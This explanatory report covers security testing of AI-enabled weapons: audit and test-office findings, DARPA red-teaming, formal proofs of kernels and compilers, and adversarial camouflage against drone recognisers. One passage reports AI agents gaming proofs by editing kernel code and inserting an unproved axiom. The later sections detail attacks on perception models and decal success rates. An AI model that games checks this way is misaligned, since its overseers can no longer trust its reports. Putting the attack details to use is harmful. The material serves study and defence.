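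Operators often did not notice the attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected. Another deliberately made its activity obvious and still went unnoticed. In one test the intrusion detector worked correctly, but its warning was always red, so the crew had learned to ignore it. When testers rebooted another system to imitate an attack, its operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal.

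Some programme offices disputed the results, saying the testers had more information about the system and more access to it than an enemy would. Testers and NSA officials replied that real attackers have no deadline and far more money, and that the extra access stands in for work a capable enemy would do beforehand.

The testers have the better argument on whether the flaws matter, because looking up a default password takes no inside knowledge and an enemy who recovers a crashed drone automatically gets some of the disputed access. The programme offices have a point about speed. A team that starts with design documents may finish in a day what would take an outsider months, so "full control within a day" does not predict how long an enemy would need.

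Other features of the tests made the weapons look safer than they were. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and outside events cut one short, leaving the team only 41 hours with the system. Teams with so little time look for the easiest way in and stop cataloguing flaws once they find it. The testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill and did not test specialised parts such as the industrial controllers that run a ship's engines. One weapon relied on its contractor's company network, which the team was not allowed to attack. GAO concluded that the known flaws were probably a small fraction of the total.

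Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been assessed. Officials at one defence agency supported this with a list of the security measures they had installed. Such a list is weak evidence, as the test reports show. One system restricted what each type of user could do but sent passwords over its internal network unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's password and log in with it.

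### The test office's results for fiscal 2025

More recent figures come from DOT&E, which oversaw 173 systems at the end of September 2025. In its reports, DOT&E judges whether a weapon can do its mission (effective), is reliable and can be maintained by its crews (suitable), and keeps working under attack, including cyber-attack (survivable).

| Judgement | Fully met in fiscal 2025 | Fully met in the previous nine years |
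|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Of the six systems that fell short on survivability, four failed outright and two passed in part, mainly because they were vulnerable to cyber-attack. Twelve systems are too few to show that the rise from 30 to 50 percent reflects real improvement. If the true rate were still 30 percent, six or more of the twelve would pass by chance about one time in eight. The systems reported on also differ from year to year.

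A passing result is also only as reliable as the test that produced it. DOT&E rated the testing as adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. It lists limits such as safety restrictions and networks or subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to test. GAO had found similar limits in 2018. In ten of its 28 system reports, DOT&E had too little data to make at least one of the three judgements.

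Some weapons get much deeper cyber testing than others. Testers first ran a cooperative assessment of the Marine Corps' new amphibious vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon, working with the programme to find as many weaknesses as possible. Almost a year later, they ran an adversarial assessment, in which they played the enemy. For two software upgrades to the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, the office plans to draw on a self-assessment and a tabletop exercise, informed by results from earlier versions. In a tabletop exercise, experts talk through possible attacks, so it can only cover attacks that at least one of them thinks of.

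DOT&E also funds red teams to attack military commands during exercises, and some of this work addresses the lack of time that weakened the earlier tests. In six campaigns in fiscal 2025, teams stayed inside military networks for long periods, as a patient enemy would. Nine other missions tested physical security, and at several sites the teams found weaknesses that let them reach computer systems. This matters for any weapon that accepts new software through a maintenance port.

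DOT&E reports that its red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. Defences may have improved, or the teams, which DOT&E says need more resources, may have fallen behind the enemies they imitate. The access figures alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### What changes when the system learned its behaviour

Testers of ordinary code can measure how much of it their tests have run. If no test has run the branch of the firing check that handles a lost navigation signal, a tool will flag it. This measure is useless for the drone's recogniser, because a typical neural network performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single photograph of an empty field runs all the code.

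The testers therefore have to cover conditions in the world instead, and no agreed list of these exists. If they varied eight conditions, such as vehicle type, distance, light and weather, with five settings for each, they would have 390,625 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 percent in each combination would take 300 pictures, all labelled correctly, or about 117 million pictures in total. The list would still omit anything the testers did not think of, such as a tank under a fishing net.

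When test pictures come from video, the number of independent trials is closer to the number of separate scenes than to the number of frames. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so a recogniser that labels the first frame correctly will usually label the next hundred correctly too. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but they contain too few independent trials to support a claimed error rate of one in 10,000.

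Test planners usually reduce the number of combinations they test by using design of experiments, a method DOT&E promotes across the services. They test a small, balanced set of conditions and fit a statistical model that predicts performance in the rest. This works if performance changes in regular ways, for example if fog reduces accuracy about as much at noon as at dusk. Attackers, however, look for irregular cases. A printed pattern can make the network miss a tank without changing its accuracy on any ordinary picture, so the statistical model would not predict the failure.

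Test results for a learned component also go out of date sooner. If the makers add 5,000 pictures of a new enemy tank and retrain the recogniser, training can shift every weight, including those that helped it recognise the old tanks. The earlier results then no longer strictly apply to the retrained version. By contrast, if the makers change the time window in the firing check, a reviewer can read the code and confirm that the rule about the permitted area hasn't changed.

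Even if the drone stays the same, the enemy can make test results outdated by changing how its vehicles look or where it parks them. A test on images from last summer applies only to similar scenes. If the enemy has since welded cages onto its tanks or started parking them beside buses, the error rate for those scenes is unknown. An enemy that learns which vehicles the drone misses also has good reason to make its other vehicles look like them.

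### DARPA's SABER exercises

DARPA's SABER programme aims to build a red team for learned components in battlefield machines. Its manager, Bastian, said in March 2025 that the Pentagon had a six-step process for testing conventional cybersecurity, from understanding the requirements to a full adversarial assessment, but only rough equivalents of the first three steps for AI. It had no equivalent of the later steps, in which a red team attacks the working system. The department also had no rules for certifying an AI red team and no test ground for one. Some groundwork had begun, though. In October 2024, DOT&E had joined an event at a naval laboratory that set AI-enabled attack tools against AI-enabled defences.

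Researchers had been fooling neural networks for a decade, but mostly under favourable conditions. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that the attackers usually had complete control of the data and access to the network's inner workings. This difference from field conditions explains DARPA's 2025 statement, mentioned earlier, that nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings. The lack of demonstrations reflects a lack of realistic trials, so it is not evidence that weapons can resist attack. The programme page for DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

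SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. In the first exercise, a driverless ground vehicle has to cross terrain to reach a goal while a red team tries to slow it down by corrupting what it perceives. In the second, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make them fail.

The red teams may combine physical tricks, network attacks, hacking and electronic warfare. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that companies' red-teaming had moved to chatbots and other generative AI, leaving aside the older machine learning that recognises objects for a weapon.

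Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the target's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack, $T$ is the time taken to produce the attack and $C$ is its cost, both scaled to a common range. The three weights $\theta$ add up to one and set how much each term counts. A vehicle that averages 20 kilometres an hour normally and 5 under attack has $P = 0.25$. Quick, cheap and damaging attacks make the denominator small and $R$ large. The aim is for $R$ to exceed its value in the first experiment by 10 percent in the second, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth.

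The formula rightly includes time and cost, because an attack that takes a year and a lot of money to prepare is less of a threat. But the formula also lets a team reach the target in very different ways. The table uses invented figures, with a weight of 0.5 on performance and 0.25 each on time and cost.

| Experiment | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$ | Change from first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.08 | – |
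| Later, with faster and cheaper attacks | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4.44 | +44% |
| Later, with more damaging attacks | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.35 | +41% |

In the second row the vehicle drives exactly as fast under attack as it did at the start, while in the third it has almost stopped. Both results meet the 40 percent target, so anyone using $R$ to judge a weapon would need to see the three terms separately.

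For the drone exercise, Bastian's slides also mistakenly define the measure under attack as the mission *failure* rate. A better attack would then raise $P$ and lower $R$, the opposite of what he intends. The formula works if $P$ compares success rates instead. For a drone that succeeds on 80 percent of missions normally and 20 percent under attack, $P$ is again 0.25.

Even a large rise in $R$ would be hard to interpret. The red team attacks the same vehicle for nine months, so part of any improvement will come from knowing that vehicle better. Bastian expects the methods to carry over to new systems because the two machines differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and possible directions of attack. Two machines are limited evidence for this, and neither moves like a fixed-wing drone diving at a tank.

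The programme may be most useful for the methods it develops and the people it trains in them. Bastian's long-term goal is a software agent that takes a description of a weapon's AI and recommends which attacks to try, replacing a team that picks them more or less at random. The software company Kitware won a $4 million contract to lead the programme's work on physical-world attacks. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it is unlikely to finish before mid-2027.

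### Who is left to do the testing

On 27 May 2025 the defense secretary ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon office that checks this work, to drop every function that the law does not require and to reduce its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee its 173 programmes. Staff assigned to particular weapons said they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

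The same staff told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, and they were describing a risk rather than flaws the office is known to have missed. Still, the warning is plausible, because fewer hours of skilled testing find fewer flaws. In its own report, DOT&E calls for more trained testers and cyber red teams to meet rising demand, and for people who can analyse data from AI-enabled systems. The office also plans to study what expertise it lost in the recent cuts.

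Testing often comes too late in a weapon's development to change the design. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers from the start and test each version as it appears. The Pentagon's rules for the two purchasing routes that receive most of the money largely omitted both practices. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one. In November 2025 the defense secretary ordered an overhaul of weapons buying that would modernise test facilities but also reduce test oversight. GAO had already finished its analysis and did not assess the order.

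The auditors were concerned mainly with speed, since major programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Early testing would also help security, because if a red team finds a flaw in a prototype's radio, engineers can still redesign it.

A separate office, the Responsible AI Division, is supposed to help the services test and monitor the AI they build. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 14 October 2026, counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026. The division had filled three of its ten posts at the time, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. A council meant to let the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from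 four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that gap that more collaboration would have helped with.

GAO surveyed officials on ten of 378 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, which include verification and real-time monitoring, KJZZ reported. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, which come from a non-binding memo. The sample is too small to show how common such gaps are. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater danger than imperfect alignment.

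For learned components, the most serious answer in the survey may be that of the three officials who did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment. Without monitoring, the first sign that test results no longer hold may be a run of missed or mistaken targets. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to staff the division and give the council a charter, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

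## Proving that code meets its specification

Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a formal proof covers every input, including those an attacker would choose. The proof holds only for the property that engineers wrote down, and only while its assumptions are true.

### A proof about the drone's radio, step by step

The drone's radio software includes a *parser*, code that turns incoming bytes into commands the rest of the program can use. Attackers target parsers because anyone with a transmitter can send them bytes. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* estimates that about 80 percent of publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities relate to parsing.

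Suppose each message starts with a type byte and a length byte $n$, followed by $n$ bytes of content. The parser copies the content into a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory with room for 64 bytes:

```
if (n > 64) reject the message;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    buffer[i] = message[i + 2];
```

A length byte can hold any value up to 255. Without the first line, a long message would overflow the buffer. With that line in place, an engineer can prove in five steps that the buffer never overflows.

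1. **Write the specification.** The parser must never write outside its buffer, whose positions run from 0 to 63.
2. **Model the program.** The model says in mathematical terms what each instruction does to the computer's memory. For common programming languages, existing tools supply most of it.
3. **State the theorem.** Let $W(m)$ be the set of positions that the parser writes to while handling message $m$. The claim is that, for every message,
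$$W(m) \subseteq \{0, 1, \dots, 63\}$$
4. **Prove it.** The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. Here it is $0 \le i \le n \le 64$. It is true at the start, because $i$ is 0 and the first line has rejected any larger $n$. If the loop continues, $i$ is less than $n$, so $i$ is at most 63 and the write lands inside the buffer. Adding one to $i$ then leaves it no greater than $n$, so the invariant is still true on the next pass.
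5. **Have a computer check the proof.** A proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. It makes no difference to the checker who wrote the proof.

The longest messages have 257 bytes, so there are about $10^{619}$ of them, and the argument covers them all. If the programmer had typed `i <= n`, step 4 would fail because $i$ could reach 64 inside the loop.

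A parser that rejected every message would also satisfy this theorem, so engineers usually prove several properties together. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe three proofs about the software on a quadcopter in DARPA's HACMS project. The first showed that the software never misuses memory, and the second that it drops any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The third showed that every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller, which rules out a parser that rejects everything.

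None of these proofs required a list of possible attacks. The blog post *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* explains why. Suppose engineers have proved that the drone's software never arms the warhead when its position reading is outside the permitted area. If an attacker could run their own code inside that software, even by a method nobody has thought of yet, they could arm the warhead outside that area, which would contradict the proof. So no such method exists. The argument works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's code could do.

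The proof can rule out an attack only if the model in step 2 is detailed enough to represent it. If the model treats memory as a set of separate variables, a buffer overflow cannot happen in the model, so the proof does not rule out overflows on the real machine.

### Cheaper methods and weaker guarantees

Writing a proof by hand is only one kind of formal method. Fisher and colleagues rank the main kinds by the effort they require and the strength of their guarantees, which mostly increase together. The table shows four of them applied to the parser.

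| Method | What the tool does | Human work | What it can show about the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type system | Rejects code that breaks the language's rules | Little, if the code is in a suitable language | It never writes outside the buffer, though it may halt instead |
| Static analysis | Works out which values each variable can take, without running the program | Little, apart from sorting out false alarms | It never writes outside the buffer |
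| Model checking | Searches all the states of a program or design | Moderate, since someone must keep the number of states manageable | It never passes on an order before checking the sender's credentials |
| Interactive proof | Checks a proof that a specialist has guided | Very high | It does exactly what a full specification demands |

Memory-safe languages such as Rust often insert a check before a write and halt the program if the memory position is out of range. An attacker can then no longer use such a write to take over a weapon's radio software, but can still crash it with a bad message unless the programmer has handled that case.

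Static analysis is the easiest method to add to ordinary programming work. In 2017, Facebook's analyser INFER could check the company's whole mobile code base in four hours and a single change in under ten minutes, so programmers could run it every time they submitted code. But it proved only that two kinds of mistake were absent. Interactive proof could establish full correctness, but at that time only for programs of up to about 100,000 lines.

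### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known product of interactive proof is seL4, a *microkernel*. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor, and a microkernel keeps only the functions that need privileged access to the hardware. The developers of seL4 completed their proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", the word that marks an unproved step in the proof tool Isabelle.

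Fisher and colleagues report that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of C and its proof has about 480,000 lines. Design and programming took two person-years, and the proof took 11. The team spent another nine improving its tools. At 13 person-years per 10,000 lines, excluding the work on tools, a million-line weapon program would take 1,300 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to size.

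A *compiler* translates source code into processor instructions, and a faulty one can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. Xavier Leroy, at the French institute INRIA, wrote a C compiler called CompCert and proved that its output behaves as the source code specifies. The code and proof together came to 42,000 lines and took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work. The first is that a compiler's correct behaviour can be stated in a sentence, whereas a microkernel's has no short description. The second is that CompCert works in more than ten separate passes, each with its own proof, whereas the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another.

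The price in speed was small. CompCert's programs ran 12 percent slower than those from the standard compiler gcc at its second optimisation level.

Both projects are still active. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that seL4 had more than a million lines of proof by 2022, and the proofs have to change whenever the code does. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Proofcraft made two advances in 2026. It completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, which show that a program on seL4 cannot read or alter another's data without permission. It also proved the correctness of seL4's real-time version on RISC-V, an open processor design. The drone would benefit from the real-time version, which is meant for computers that run critical and less critical tasks together, such as an autopilot and a recogniser. Proofcraft is now adapting the correctness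 proof to 64-bit Arm with DARPA funding.

In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that its compiler had been qualified for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 airliners. This was the first time that makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler as evidence towards certification.

### What a proof leaves out

In 2011 John Regehr reported on Csmith, a tool that tests compilers by feeding them random C programs. It had found 325 bugs in various compilers, including CompCert, which is partly verified. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which its developers had not yet verified, and in its model of the hardware. The middle of the compiler, which the proof covered, had none of the bugs that Csmith found in that part of every other compiler. Regehr's team spent about six years of processor time trying to make CompCert produce wrong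 code and failed.

The developers have since fixed and verified the front end, but the proof still does not cover every step from source code to running program. According to AbsInt's *CompCert C Compiler* (2025), it runs from the syntax tree, an internal representation of the source code, to assembly code. Another program then turns the assembly code into the bytes that the processor runs.

seL4 has edges of its own. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code that the developers check by hand. In 2026 the project audited the code that its proofs do not cover, and release 17.0.0 fixed a series of flaws there, some of them relevant to security. Anthropic had reported a number of them. The previous release, from July, shows the other side. Several of the flaws it fixed had come to light while engineers were proving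 the real-time version correct, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). A weapon maker who advertises "verified seL4" should therefore be able to say which version, processor and settings the drone uses, and whether a proof exists for that combination.

Many devices write directly to memory without going through the processor, and the drone's camera would probably do so because pictures are large. seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave properly. Some chips contain a unit that can confine a device to its own part of memory, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of seL4 takes this unit into account. An enemy who tampered with the camera's internal software might therefore overwrite the kernel without contradicting any theorem. Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, argue that the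 problem is general because a modern chip contains many small processors running software that nobody should simply trust. The proofs also do not cover timing, so a hostile program might still work out a secret from how long an operation takes.

The specification can also be mistaken. The radio parser above has a serious flaw that its proof does not cover. If a message claims 60 bytes of content but contains only 10, the parser copies those 10 and then the 50 bytes that follow them in memory. The theorem is still true because every write lands inside the buffer, but the program has read data that it should not have. If the drone then repeats the content in its reply, it sends those bytes to the attacker. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, also came from a missing length check and let attackers read secret keys. The fix for the parser is to add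 one more comparison to the code and prove a second theorem, about reads.

Proofs about the software also can't rule out interference with its radio link or errors in its sensors. Fisher and colleagues point out that jamming can keep messages from reaching the quadcopter, and their third theorem doesn't cover those messages. For the firing check, engineers can prove that the drone never arms when its *measured* position is outside the permitted area, but to prove the same about its *actual* position, they would have to assume that the navigation receiver is accurate.

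Even if every part of a weapon is correct, the weapon as a whole may not be. Anjana Rajan, a former White House cyber official, says in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability." The drone described earlier, which combines an old picture with a new position, is an example. To rule out that error, engineers would need to prove a theorem about the recogniser, the clock and the firing check together.

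### How far AI has cut the cost

In September 2026, dozens of AI agents working under one researcher at Anthropic completed a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Software proofs involve shallower mathematics and far more detail, but their cost has also fallen sharply.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework, and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the rental of some computers. Two people working for 102 days is about seven person-months, compared with eleven person-years for the original seL4 proof.

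seL4's proofs cover leaks of information between programs, but those for xv6 do not. The xv6 theorem also guarantees only that any output will be correct, not that the system will ever produce one. In other respects xv6 was harder to verify. It runs on several processor cores at once and includes a file system, and the proof covers the finished machine code, including start-up. Its programmers had not written it with proof in mind. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing code, because writing code and proof together was much easier. Most weapons software already exists, so a method that works on old code would be much more useful to the military than one that requires new code.

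The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. One of them had gone unnoticed because programmers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. The emulator starts with a memory feature switched on that should be off under the official specification. xv6 relied on that feature, so it worked on the emulator but would have failed on a processor that followed the specification.

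Agents may help even more with maintaining a proof than with writing the first one. Any change to xv6 moves instructions in memory and breaks parts of the proof. The researchers updated the proof for 26 new versions of the kernel. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time, and the slowest took 12 hours. A weapon would still need its flight tests after a patch, but engineers could learn on the same day whether the patch had broken a previously proved property.

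Other projects provide similar evidence. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes agents that wrote both security software and the proofs about it in SPARK, a programming language designed for verification. The software included encryption and TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combined a language model with Isabelle's own tools and proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from the seL4 kernel. That saves a great deal of labour but does not verify a kernel, since a single unproved step can leave the main theorem unproved. People had also already stated every theorem in the benchmark.

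Agents sometimes cheat when they cannot prove a claim. One changed the xv6 kernel's code to make a proof about its file system work. In another attempt, an agent added the missing claim as an axiom, a statement that the checker accepts without proof, but an automatic report of all axioms exposed this. The claim was unprovable because the code contained a bug that the agent had not noticed.

The checker did not catch a different mistake. The agents had proved that the file system survives power failures, but their theorem assumed that the computer restarted each time with a fresh copy of the original disk. This assumption made the theorem useless, although the proof was valid. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full.

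### Military programmes

DARPA has been trying to move formal methods out of the laboratory since HACMS, whose helicopter resisted a red team for six weeks. Several current programmes deal with old code. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) describes Assured Micropatching, which repairs programs when only the machine code survives. In a test on an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, attackers who had got into the system could not make it do anything its operator had not approved. V-SPELLS helps modernise large old systems piece by piece, and TRACTOR, on DARPA's list from April 2025, aims to translate C programs into Rust.

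PROVERS, which is funding the seL4 work on Arm, addresses the shortage of specialists. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 formal-methods experts. The programme builds tools for engineers who aren't specialists and tries to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. The xv6 agents now do such repairs in minutes or hours.

In September 2025 the Army and DARPA were also planning a larger demonstration with the Air Force and Navy. The Army was considering a whole line of purchases for the demonstration instead of a single vehicle.

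Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90 percent of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. They give no calculation for it, and DARPA has an interest in the answer. The figure is plausible for coding errors such as buffer overflows, but it seems too high for weapons as a whole, given what GAO's testers found. For example, proving that a login program works correctly does not stop an attacker from logging in with a factory password that was never changed. The Army authors also say that formal methods are no "silver bullet" and that large neural networks give attackers new openings.

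### The specification becomes the bottleneck

Software correctness has no short statement whose meaning everyone agrees on. The main theorem about xv6, a kernel of under 7,000 lines, rests on 4,627 lines of definitions written for the project and about 21,000 lines from the official model of the processor. Anyone who wants to know what the researchers proved has to trust or read all of those lines. Fermat's Last Theorem, by comparison, takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^k + b^k = c^k$ when $k$ is greater than 2. Mathematicians agree on what that means, so little is left to dispute once a checker accepts the proof.

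Projects can share part of this burden by using the same processor model, which engineers can test against real machines. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 differences from their model. Most were harmless, but in one serious case the model's disk carried out requests in order while the emulator's disk could reorder them, so the researchers had to correct the model and repair the proofs that relied on it.

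Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents wrote proofs well once they had a clear goal, but were bad at choosing abstractions, the simplified concepts used to describe the system. When the researchers had not fully understood a problem themselves, the agents worked on it for days without finishing. Each time, the researchers solved this by discarding the work and stating the goal more precisely.

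For a weapon, some of the missing precision concerns the use of force. The firing check requires that "the operator has approved the target", which leaves open whether an approval expires. If the operator approves a truck and the link then fails, the drone may reach the truck ten minutes later, when civilians are standing beside it. An engineer could specify that approval lasts 30 seconds or that it lasts the whole mission, and agents could prove the code correct for either specification. Commanders and their legal advisers have to choose before anyone starts the proof.

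## Manipulating a learned system through what it perceives

The drone's recogniser can have bug-free code and still label a tank as a truck, because the label depends on its learned weights. An enemy can search for images that it mislabels.

### How small changes add up

In effect, training sorts every possible picture into regions, one for each label. The border between two regions is the *decision boundary*. The training pictures determine where this boundary runs near them, and everywhere else it is an extrapolation. They are a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, since a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness can take about $10^{24082}$ forms, and a large training set might contain a few million.

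An attacker wants to push a picture across the boundary with as small a change as possible. This is easiest to see in a recogniser with a linear score, which multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each of its $d$ pixels by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i$$

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. To lower it, the attacker does the reverse. All the changes then push the same way, and the total shift is

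$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

If an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.02$ can lower the score $s$ by $0.02 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.01 = 2$. A person would probably not notice the change, which is about five of the 256 brightness levels. The firing check uses $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is always between 0 and 1. A tank with $s = 3$ gets 0.95 and passes the threshold of 0.9. After the attack, $s$ is 1, the result falls to 0.73, and the drone does not fire.

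Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves, because about half of the changes would raise the score and half would lower it. A recogniser that handles grainy pictures well can therefore fail on a deliberate pattern no stronger than the grain.

A printed patch relies on the same sum. It covers few pixels but can change each of them a lot. In the example, changing 400 pixels (4 percent of the picture) by 0.5 each also moves the score by 2.

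Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave almost linearly over small changes, so tiny effects add up as they do in linear models.

*The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes networks that mistook slightly altered pictures of school buses for ostriches, and turtles for rifles. The laws of war normally protect school buses, so the worst case for the strike drone is that its recogniser labels one as a tank. An attack can also mislead an operator who asks why the machine chose a label. In another experiment the paper cites, a network correctly labelled an altered picture of a truck, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck.

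### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the weights and can calculate how the score responds to each pixel. A *black-box* attacker doesn't have the weights, but may be able to submit many pictures and compare the outputs, or train a similar network and attack that one in the hope that the result also works on the original. Such *transfer* is possible because networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar cues.

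Researchers have for years hidden simulated vehicles from detectors using black-box attacks, which don't require access to a detector's internals. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes an early method in which researchers trained a stand-in network to predict how a detector would score a camouflaged vehicle, then searched for the camouflage with the lowest predicted score. More recent work often designs a pattern against one detector and tries it on others. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for example, uses a white-box attack on the YOLOv3 detector to design vehicle camouflage and treats all other detectors as black boxes.

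An attack usually weakens when it is transferred to a network it was not designed for. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs and tested them on simulated drone pictures. They subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size to isolate the effect of the pattern. Against a network called ConvNeXt-T, the decal designed for it gained 15.2 percentage points, and a decal designed for a second network, Swin-T, gained 6.0. Against Swin-T, its own decal gained 5.6 points and the ConvNeXt-T decal gained 3.2. Transfer therefore removed roughly 40 to 60 percent of the effect, though each figure comes from a single run.

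The first white-box attack on Swin-T succeeded on only 0.5 percent of vehicles, compared with 0.3 percent for the ordinary decal, so the network looked immune. The search method was at fault, and correcting it raised the rate to 5.9 percent. A defender who sees one attack fail may therefore have learned only that the attack was poor.

Weapons makers should plan for attackers who have full access to the recognition model, known as the white-box case. An enemy can recover the model from a wrecked weapon, as Ukrainian investigators did after the Zaporizhzhia strike.

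### Printed patterns seen from the air

An attacker with paint or vinyl has less freedom than one who can edit the image directly. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, the pattern has to fit on the vehicle, and distance blurs fine detail. In one of Shrestha and colleagues' settings, each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, so a decal two metres across filled only about 36 by 36 pixels.

The researchers measured the colours that a particular printer could produce and designed a decal using only those colours. The table shows how often the decal succeeded in simulation against SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel in an image. The researchers had access to the network's weights.

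| Viewing condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Within 10° of straight down | 28.9% |
| 30° to 40° from straight down | 7.4% |
| 60° to 70° from straight down | 0% |
| 19 to 30 metres up, camera looking nearly straight down | 69.1% |
| 30 to 40 metres up, same view | 18.2% |
| 50 to 63 metres up, same view | 3.6% |
| Morning light | 17.4% |
| Midday light | 11.8% |
| Evening light | 10.8% |

Angle and height affected how well the decal worked far more than light did. A strike drone often approaches at a slant, so its camera would first capture a roof decal at angles where the decal hardly worked in the simulation. As the drone dives, the decal fills more of the picture and probably becomes more effective, but less time remains for a lost target to change the outcome.

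The decals barely worked against networks that draw boxes around objects, like the one in the example drone. None beat an ordinary decal by more than 2.6 percentage points. Between half and nine tenths of the raw success came from putting any object of that size on the roof.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. The detector still found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of pictures that matched the simulated heights. The decal succeeded once, from closer than the simulation had covered. For the 21 matched pairs, the exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 13.3 percent on the true success rate, which doesn't rule out the 12.1 percent seen in simulation. That limit may be too low, because the pairs show only seven separate poses, and seven independent trials would give a limit of 35 percent. The researchers say that nobody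 should cite the limit as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report much larger effects on a detector that draws boxes around objects. They trained YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars, then used full access to the model to design a roof patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and long strips to lay around the car. Digitally inserting the roof patch into pictures cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 percent to 6 percent, and inserting the strips cut it to 7 percent.

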